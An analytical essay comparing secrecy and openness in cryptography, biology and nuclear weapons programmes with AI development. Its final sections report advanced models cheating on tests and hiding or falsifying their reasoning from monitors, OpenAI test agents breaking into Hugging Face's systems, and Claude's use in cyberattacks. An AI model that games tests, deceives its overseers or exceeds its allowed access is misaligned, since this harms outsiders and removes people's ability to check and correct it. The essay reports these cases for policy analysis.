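Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was expensive for an army with thousands of radios. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British cipher agency, suggested that this step might be unnecessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another. According to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, GCHQ correctly decided that the method was too expensive to use at the time.

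Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this when they published the idea in November 1976. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. A receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with another number, 3. To send the message 4, the sender multiplies three 4s together to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver uses the two primes to work out a private number, 7, then multiplies seven 31s together and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who split 33 into its primes could also work out the private number and read the message. Real systems use products hundreds of digits long, which no published method could split in a reasonable time.

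GCHQ did not reveal its discovery until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The agency had hidden for 24 years that it found the method first, but the method itself stayed secret for only about four of them.

The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, also knew the method and wanted to keep it secret. According to the NSA's declassified history, its staff had reviewed Rivest's application for a research grant without noticing where it might lead. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing on plain paper, warned the organisers of a cryptography conference that publishing their papers might break arms export law. A reporter for *Science* soon traced him to the agency. The NSA then drafted a law that would have let a government board restrict cryptographic information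 for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but Congress never seriously considered it. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic work, refused to let the NSA control its grants.

Publication let outsiders test each method before people depended on it. NIST, the American standards agency, published dozens of candidates for a new encryption standard and invited everyone to attack them. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on one processor core. NIST issued the first standards from this contest in 2024, so users have a replacement ready for the internet cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses.

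### What the NSA did to DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for American government offices and banks, is a good argument for secret expertise. IBM designed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. Some NSA staff objected to helping because a strong public cipher would also protect foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently learned that the Soviet Union was intercepting large numbers of American telephone calls, and the staff who wanted better protection won the argument.

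IBM's designers already knew about an attack that outsiders had not discovered. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how it works. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The same key is used on both messages in a pair, so comparing the results cancels part of its effect. If a given difference between the messages often produces a particular difference between their encrypted versions, enough pairs will reveal the key.

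The designers of DES chose its central tables so that a given difference between two inputs never produced any particular difference between the outputs more than a quarter of the time. They also arranged the connections so that a change in one table spread to others. DES scrambles each message sixteen times, and an attacker must be lucky at nearly every stage, so an attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, which is hardly practical.

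The IBM team knew about this attack by 1974. After talks with the NSA, they did not publish it, because it worked on many ciphers and the United States would lose an advantage if others learned of it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and began publishing it in 1990. In the meantime, the Japanese company NTT had designed a cipher called FEAL, which was broken by attacks of this kind. Keeping the attack secret protected DES, but it also left other designers to repeat a mistake that IBM already knew about.

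The NSA's involvement also weakened DES. According to its own history, the agency wanted DES to resist every attack except brute force, which means trying every possible key, and pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 EFF, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tried 88 billion keys a second. The table shows how long such a machine would need to try every key of each length.

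| Key length | Who wanted or used it | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES as adopted in 1977 | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's earlier plan for DES | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 435,000 years |

The machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possibilities. Academics could examine the key length, and had rightly complained about it since before the government adopted DES. At a conference in 1976, critics estimated that breaking DES would cost about $9 million. They also suspected, apparently wrongly, that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in the tables. A Senate committee cleared the agency, but many academics remained suspicious because the designers would not explain the reasons for the design.

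### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government proposed a much stronger cipher for telephones and computers, with a built-in way for the police to decrypt conversations. The NSA designed the cipher and kept it secret. The cipher would run on the Clipper chip, which would attach an encrypted copy of each conversation's key to the conversation. Two agencies would each hold half of a second key that unlocked this copy, and would give their halves to investigators who had a warrant.

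Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, wondered what would stop people from using the cipher without sending a usable copy of the key. The NSA had given him a device containing a similar chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the receiving chip's check of the attached copy was too weak. By trial and error, a user could make a false copy that passed, which would keep the conversation secure against everyone, including the police.

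The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page in June 1994. Blaze's managers at AT&T supported publication, even though AT&T was the only company selling a full product based on Clipper. NIST replied that the system still met its basic aim. It was partly right, since the flaw did not expose honest users to eavesdroppers. But the flaw let the people police most wanted to hear avoid surveillance, and the system had been built to prevent that.

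Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it required a special chip when software could encrypt messages almost for free, and because a store of everyone's keys would have tempted thieves. By about 2000 the government had given up on the idea and relaxed its export rules. In the latest annual figures Blaze had, investigators encountered strong encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence, although the police had feared it would. Those figures date from before encrypted messaging became common on phones, so they don't show how much encryption hinders the police today.

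### The bird flu papers

Openness is harder to defend when a publication could help someone start an epidemic. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The natural virus rarely passed between humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

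In December 2011 a board that advised the US government on dangerous biology asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the methods. Supporters of full publication said that countries with infected poultry needed to know which mutations to look for. Opponents feared that someone could follow the methods to make a dangerous virus. Many people would have accepted showing the details only to approved scientists, but nobody had a system for choosing those scientists or keeping the information among them.

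Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012 and did not resume them for a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the American board looked at revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

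No known attack has used the papers, but this is only mildly reassuring, because few groups have both the skill to repeat such work and a reason to. If an attack did happen, doctors could not protect the public as quickly as a software company can release a fix. At the time, making a vaccine against a new strain of flu took about six months.

The public argument about H5N1 also began too late, when the viruses already existed. Pollack had objected to Berg's experiment before Berg did it, and Cambridge had held its hearings before Harvard's laboratory opened. If the H5N1 teams had announced their plans, critics could have questioned them without anyone publishing instructions for making the viruses.

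### Which parts of AI are safe to publish

Cryptographers gained from openness because they could repair or replace a faulty cipher, and because an attacker gained little from seeing a good one. Since the nineteenth century, they have tried to build ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key. Publishing the rules for containing recombinant DNA similarly helped biologists work safely and was of no use to anyone trying to make a weapon. Publishing the H5N1 methods was different because an attacker might gain a great deal and the defenders had no quick repair.

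AI developers could publish several kinds of information, and the balance is different for each.

| What a developer might publish | Can people repair the faults it reveals? | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and reports of accidents | Often, if the developer hosts the model | Usually little, if the report omits dangerous details |
| The design of a safeguard | Partly; new ways around it keep appearing | Help in getting around it |
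| Training methods | Yes; other researchers can test and improve them | A quicker way to build a rival model |
| A flaw in widely used software | Yes, but often slowly | A way in until users install the repair |
| Model weights | In new versions, but not in copies people already have | The model itself, with safeguards they may be able to remove |

A company that hosts its model can change a filter for every user within hours, much faster than banks could replace DES. But many faults in AI models are harder to repair than a weak check on a chip. When developers train a model to refuse one trick, users find another. Nobody has designed an AI safeguard that stays reliable when attackers know exactly how it works, as a good cipher does.

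The case for open-weight models draws heavily on cryptography. The comparison works for models that add little to what an attacker can already get, because outsiders can find faults in them with little harm to anyone else. It fails for a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, because publishing its weights would be closer to publishing the H5N1 methods.

Test results and accident reports are a much better fit, because they are the part of an AI company's work most like a published cipher, and companies can release them without releasing the model. A company can also let outsiders test a model without releasing it. Blaze found the flaw in Clipper without seeing the secret cipher inside the chip. He needed a device he could experiment on, permission to publish, and an employer that did not punish him for embarrassing it.

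## Has the harm come from outsiders or from insiders?

Simple arithmetic supports both the fear of outsiders and the fear of insiders. Opponents of publishing the H5N1 methods feared that one reader among thousands would use them to start an epidemic, while opponents of a single AI project fear the few people who would run it.

Suppose any group with the technology can do great harm on its own, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2 per cent for one group, about 10 per cent for five and about 64 per cent for fifty, even though each of the fifty is no more malicious than the single group.

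Although extra people make a technology more dangerous when each can act alone, they make it safer when each can stop the others. Suppose that three people hold the technology jointly and any of them can block the others. Each fails to block an abuse 5 per cent of the time, perhaps from fear, loyalty or inattention. An abuse gets through only if all three fail together, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 8,000. One person with the same failure rate would let through one in 20.

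Five competing AI companies differ from the three joint holders because none of them can veto what another does with its own model. The others may still expose an abuse or build a defence against it. The one-in-8,000 figure better fits a board inside a single project, or a developer, a regulator and a court that must all agree.

Both results also assume independence, meaning that knowing how one party behaves doesn't help you predict how another will. If the fifty groups would either all act or all refrain, the chance of harm is 2 per cent, not 64. The three holders might all owe their jobs to the same president, or believe the same false report. If such a link makes all three fail together one time in a hundred, abuse gets through about once in 99 cases, roughly 80 times as often as before. The committees and the court that oversaw the NSA both relied mainly on the agency itself for information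 about its collection of telephone records.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can also do harm while trying to do good. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each could take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates its value with random error. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that. But one person is enough to cause the harm, and that person will be whoever overestimated the step's value the most.

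If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the step's true value is −1, and people's errors in judging that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then gets it wrong about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

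One of the paper's historical examples is the American magazine *The Progressive*. In the late 1970s, its staff figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published the mechanism. They thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all four had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues don't say whether publication did harm. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, did harm when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting.

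Their remedy is to act alone less often than one's own judgement suggests. People should share their reasons with each other if they can, and otherwise demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the action's value to be above 0. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1.

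Vetoes cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic holder can block a good decision alone. If each of three holders independently made this mistake 5 per cent of the time, they would block about one good decision in seven.

An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, observes that people cite the curse especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden also act unilaterally. By the same formula, if thousands of people know about an abuse, at least one is likely to report it. Compartmentalisation makes a harmful leak less likely but leaves fewer people who could report wrongdoing.

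### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The number of people who can act alone matters more when each can do more damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (a useful technology) or grey (one that is mixed in its effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

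Bostrom imagines a 1933 in which Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. The government could close every physics department, but the students would wonder why, and some would guess. Once cities started to blow up, governments might confiscate glass and raid homes to find it. He thinks it is lucky that the material for real nuclear bombs is hard to make.

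Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and they have no dependable way to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

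The danger depends on how easy a weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a deadly enough germ, a single success would kill billions.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not argue that it is true. The paper doesn't straightforwardly support keeping technology in few hands, because another danger it describes is a weapon that gives a few powerful states a reason to strike first. Bostrom also thinks governments would need far greater powers of surveillance and policing to protect a world threatened by small groups, and opponents of concentration fear those powers as much as the weapons.

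In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Asya Bergal worries that very many people could become able to build dangerous advanced AI before anyone can build a safe version. She points out that small teams soon reproduce the leaders' results with far fewer resources, and that large AI organisations are poorly equipped to keep software secret. She presents the worry as an intuition and asks whether others find it plausible.

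### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo came close to being a well-funded example of the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the sect grew from a yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, with offices in three other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided to hasten it. The change apparently followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

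The sect tried biological weapons first. It made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. It sprayed some of this near two American naval bases, an airport and the parliament, but apparently nobody fell ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned and showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 the sect tried to spread anthrax from the roof of its building. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until 1995.

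The most likely explanation is that the sect never had a dangerous strain of either germ. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with one, because its members would have struggled at nearly every later step. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Richard Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

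The sect did make the nerve agent sarin, and its members released it in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). By then Asahara had concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

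Aum also worked much like a closed programme. About a dozen leaders carried out the attacks, and ordinary members staffed the weapons plants, probably often without knowing what they were making. Bleek cautions that one unusually incompetent sect may not be typical, and a more careful group might do better. But Aum had millions of dollars, scientifically trained members and a willingness to kill on a large scale, and its biological programme still failed because it lacked practical skill. The danger from AI therefore depends partly on whether a model can supply that skill.

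### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did far more than Aum to spread a dangerous technology. In May 1972 he joined a subcontractor of a Dutch uranium enrichment company (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*). Within a week he was visiting the company's plant, with his employers' consent but without official clearance. In 1974 the company gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to documents about newer German centrifuges so that he could translate them. Dutch intelligence suspected him, but American officials, who wanted to keep watching him, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

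Pakistan gave Khan his own laboratory, which first enriched uranium in 1978. In the mid-1980s he reportedly started ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services did not notice that he had become a seller. His network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iraq apparently turned down an offer because it suspected a trap. Libya ordered about a million parts for 10,000 centrifuges. Many came from a Malaysian factory whose representatives said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities took five containers off a ship bound for Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

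RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) says it is still unclear how much Khan's network helped its customers. Much of the equipment was second-hand, and some was so bad that Khan had to replace it. Libya hardly unpacked what it bought. Iran got centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s and has since developed at least four generations of centrifuges, though it also bought a lot of technology elsewhere. RUSI says no comparable network has appeared in the past two decades.

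Khan was an insider, first at the Dutch subcontractor and then as head of a state laboratory. In February 2004 he confessed on television, saying he had made the transfers on his own initiative, and President Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. The Pakistani government says it did not know about the transfers. But military staff from the laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, and in 1999 the government published an advertisement that listed centrifuges among the equipment for export. Either one insider supplied three countries on his own, or a state that already had the technology chose to help spread it.

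### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI put 600,000 working hours into the case. The Justice Department closed it in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 without being tried. He always maintained his innocence, according to *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011).

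Part of the case against Ivins was a flask of spores at Fort Detrick. A National Research Council committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found that the link between the flask and the letters was weaker than the Justice Department had said. The genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask, but it did not rule out other sources, because the same mutations might have arisen separately. The committee did not examine the rest of the investigation and took no view on anyone's guilt.

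The attacker was still probably an insider of some kind. The letters contained the Ames strain, which came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Army laboratory received it and later shared it with other laboratories around the world, so whoever sent the letters probably had access to one of these laboratories or knew somebody who did. The letters killed five people, while Aum, which had thousands of members, apparently harmed nobody with anthrax.

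If Ivins did send the anthrax letters, it was possible because he could work alone with the spores. American nuclear crews work under a two-person rule, so nobody is alone with a weapon. The 2 per cent calculation applies to employees as well as outside groups. After 2001 the US government greatly expanded its biodefence research, which gave more people access to dangerous germs.

### Nine nuclear states

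In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them.

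Kennedy was wrong about the number, but his fear may have been reasonable. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said the spread would happen "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Bombs also stayed expensive, and many countries relied on an ally's weapons instead. Nobody can say how much each of these limited the spread. SIPRI thinks the treaty system is now weakening, since three review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed final document.

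So far, governments have killed far more people with weapons of mass destruction than small groups have. The table lists some of the best-known deliberate attacks.

| Attack | Who carried it out | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | US government | About 110,000 to 210,000 |
| Chemical attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Iraqi government | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Syrian government, according to the United States and others | Several hundred to about 1,400 |
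| Sarin attack in Tokyo, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | 13 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An Army scientist, according to the Justice Department | 5 |

These figures partly reflect who had the weapons. Governments had large stocks of them for decades, while hardly any small group could make one, so we can't infer from the table what would happen if many could. The figures do count against the idea that a dangerous technology is safe once only governments have it. None of these governments had a court or legislature that could veto the attack.

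### Can AI give small groups dangerous abilities?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. When the company had people write plans for obtaining such a weapon, those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial tested planning, but Aum's difficulties were mostly practical.

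The research organisation Active Site ran a better test of practical skill in mid-2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5 per cent of the people with AI models completed the main tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that chatbots had not yet replaced hands-on experience. But models have improved a great deal since, so the result is only weak reassurance about those of December 2026.

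The evidence of misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. That November it said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though its output sometimes included made-up findings.

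In February 2026, Amazon described a case that is more relevant to small groups. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group, apparently with limited skills, used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers relied on weak passwords and tended to give up when a target was well defended. AI let them attack many more places at once but did not make them experts. Open-weight models have since become better at such work, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed.

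The most widespread documented misuse needs no skill. In the days around New Year 2026, users had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Outsiders made the requests, but xAI had chosen to offer the tool with weak safeguards.

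There is much less evidence of abuse by people inside AI companies. The AI-enabled coups that Forethought describes are still hypothetical. The clearest real cases are minor and also involve Grok. In February 2025 an xAI executive blamed an employee for an instruction telling the chatbot to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said someone had changed its instructions without authorisation.

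Companies have good reason to look for customers who misuse their models, and several publish what they find. They have less reason to investigate their own executives. The public noticed both changes to Grok because people could use it, but they could not have noticed a similar change to an unreleased model.

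## Do the precedents fit AI as it is developed now?

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model, which is an important similarity to the plutonium plant at Hanford. The two differ in most other ways. Governments built nuclear bombs and germ weapons for war, while companies build AI models mainly to sell. Lessons from the secret weapons programmes may still apply, but only if what went wrong in them can also go wrong in a company.

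### What researchers use the bomb for

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Between them, they cover the invention of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and the regulation of power plants. Critics say AI is too different from nuclear technology for these lessons to apply, because it has countless civilian uses, is developed by private companies and consists mostly of software. Hatz answers that many researchers who make the comparison use it for purposes other than copying a nuclear institution, and that these purposes require much less similarity.

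Some of them borrow concepts. Nuclear strategists spent decades working out how fear of retaliation keeps rivals from attacking each other. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states restrain each other by threatening the kind of sabotage that Barnett and Scher considered. Even someone who dislikes the policy can use the concept to ask what it would require.

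Researchers also study nuclear history to learn what would not work for AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure uranium, but software is hard to track and changes quickly, so several researchers propose that inspectors track advanced chips instead. Hatz notes that this approach also has limits, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

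The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also makes radical proposals for AI easier to discuss, because it shows that people in a government with a monopoly once seriously considered giving up that monopoly. It doesn't show that such a proposal would succeed.

Hatz's defence is convincing for these purposes, but it doesn't support the claim that secrecy will make AI more dangerous because it made plutonium production more dangerous. That argument only works if the same causes are present. Her sample also favours people who find the comparison useful, because she searched for phrases such as "lessons from" and left out works that made no recommendations for AI.

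### Where AI differs from the bomb

In their 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe listed the ways that nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. Some parts of the list are more accurate today than others.

The most obvious difference is still that companies lead AI development, whereas governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. A company has customers and investors who want to know what they are paying for, so it can't hide its existence as the Manhattan Project did, though it can hide a particular model. Congress can, at least in principle, cut the budget of a government programme, but it can't cut a company's budget.

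The Atomic Energy Act's automatic secrecy would be hard to extend to private AI researchers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that doing so would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts would probably treat the secrecy as a "prior restraint" and allow it only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects algorithms but probably not model weights, so the government could stop the release of model weights more easily than the publication of a paper.

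Zaidi and Dafoe also point to AI's wide economic use. Nuclear technology had little clear economic value in the 1940s and was used in only a few places. AI is already a major commercial technology, so the public would lose more if it were restricted. Wide use also gives millions of people a chance to notice faults, though only in models they can use.

Verification is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Other countries could detect a nuclear test and, later, count missiles, but training a model produces no explosion to detect, and controls on AI's supply chain would disrupt more of the economy. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks inspectors could make verification manageable by concentrating on chips.

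The dangers of AI were also harder to see than those of nuclear weapons. In 1945 the world saw what the bomb had done to two cities, while the AI accidents people feared in 2021 could seem subtle, theoretical or far-fetched. They seem less so after the incidents of 2026, but no AI accident has yet shocked the world as Hiroshima did.

Zaidi and Dafoe also expected AI accidents to be harder to prevent than nuclear ones, because AI is a complex adaptive system and bombs and power plants are not. Hanford's engineers had to predict where the wind would carry the iodine, but the iodine did not respond to their precautions. An AI model may get around a safeguard in a way its developers never considered. If so, making a secret AI project safe would be harder than the nuclear record suggests.

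The earlier description of AI as more public than nuclear technology has held up least well. It still fits the basic methods, but AI has become more like nuclear weapons in this respect because the leading companies now keep their best models and many of their newest methods to themselves.

### One person's decision

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to act, how safety works in each field, and the talk of a new Manhattan Project. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas most American officials who have invoked the Manhattan Project meant the opposite.

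Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

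But a nuclear weapon can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously. The company therefore has some time to reconsider, at least if it hosts the model and can withdraw it. An executive can also create a danger without releasing anything, by letting staff use an unsafe model internally. Outsiders are much less likely to hear about that decision than about a release.

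### The programmes nobody hears about

A more basic problem is that secret programmes are more likely to become public when something goes wrong. Suppose governments ran 100 of them and 20 had a serious accident. If 18 of those accidents eventually became public, along with 8 of the other 80 programmes, historians would know of 26 programmes, and 69 per cent of those would have had a serious accident, compared with 20 per cent of all 100.

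Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, did a lot of good in secret. The CIA and the Air Force disguised it as a scientific project called Discoverer, and the government declassified it only in 1995. Its photographs helped to show that the missile gap did not exist. It seldom comes up in arguments about AI and secrecy, perhaps because it involved no disaster.

Governments have also hidden some accidents, which biases the record the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger. We therefore can't use the number of accidents in famous programmes to estimate how often secrecy leads to an accident.

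The known cases are also few and overlapping. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project's plants, many of its people and its habits of secrecy, so the iodine releases at Hanford, the plutonium injections and the suppressed reports on workers' health are closer to one case than to three. Zaidi and Dafoe add that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

Most of these programmes served war or preparation for it, so it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of haste. AI companies are also in a hurry, which makes this less of a problem for the comparison. But a wartime government can ask people to accept risks that customers and courts would not accept from a company.

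The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries instead that people choose comparisons with a reassuring ending. They remember the nuclear arms race as something governments managed. That memory reflects survivorship bias, because a full nuclear war would have left far fewer people to draw lessons from it.

Zaidi and Dafoe offer a partial remedy. They treat the early nuclear years as roughly a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. They therefore recommend studying how officials received information and made decisions, and giving less weight to outcomes. For example, we know why workers at Oak Ridge handled uranium carelessly, even though we don't know how many other secret plants had the same problem. We can look for the same causes in AI companies.

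### What employees say about unreleased models

In the November 2026 Axios article *AI employees sound alarm*, Madison Mills wrote that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that researchers had found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

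Part of the problem is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Developers have tried to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at the companies have also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would make AI development much more like the closed programmes of the past.

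An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel's proposal for 90 days of public use shares that premise. Anthropic's spokesperson also said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

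Two dozen people are a small sample, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The account is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside the companies, but weaker evidence of how many employees share the fear. Neither company denied the fear in the replies Mills quotes.

These employees have been heard more widely than the Chicago scientists were in 1945. Szilard's petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima, but the AI employees could reach the public through a reporter, and their employers responded. But publicity has not given the employees a say in the decision, and some told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

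### When an internal test harms outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

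An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool also raised an alert in June, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

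This resembles the Green Run, when Jack Healy went ahead although the weather did not meet the plan's conditions. In both cases, people inside knew something was wrong, and the outsiders at risk could not object because they did not know about it. But Hanford released its iodine on purpose, while OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

OpenAI was also far quicker to explain what had happened. It published a technical report on 26 August, little more than a month after the incident, whereas Hanford's neighbours waited 36 years to learn about the Green Run. The incident would have been hard to hide, because the victim was another technology company. A developer could much more easily keep quiet about an incident that affected only its own computers.

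Many other incidents are not yet public. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models. These included failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

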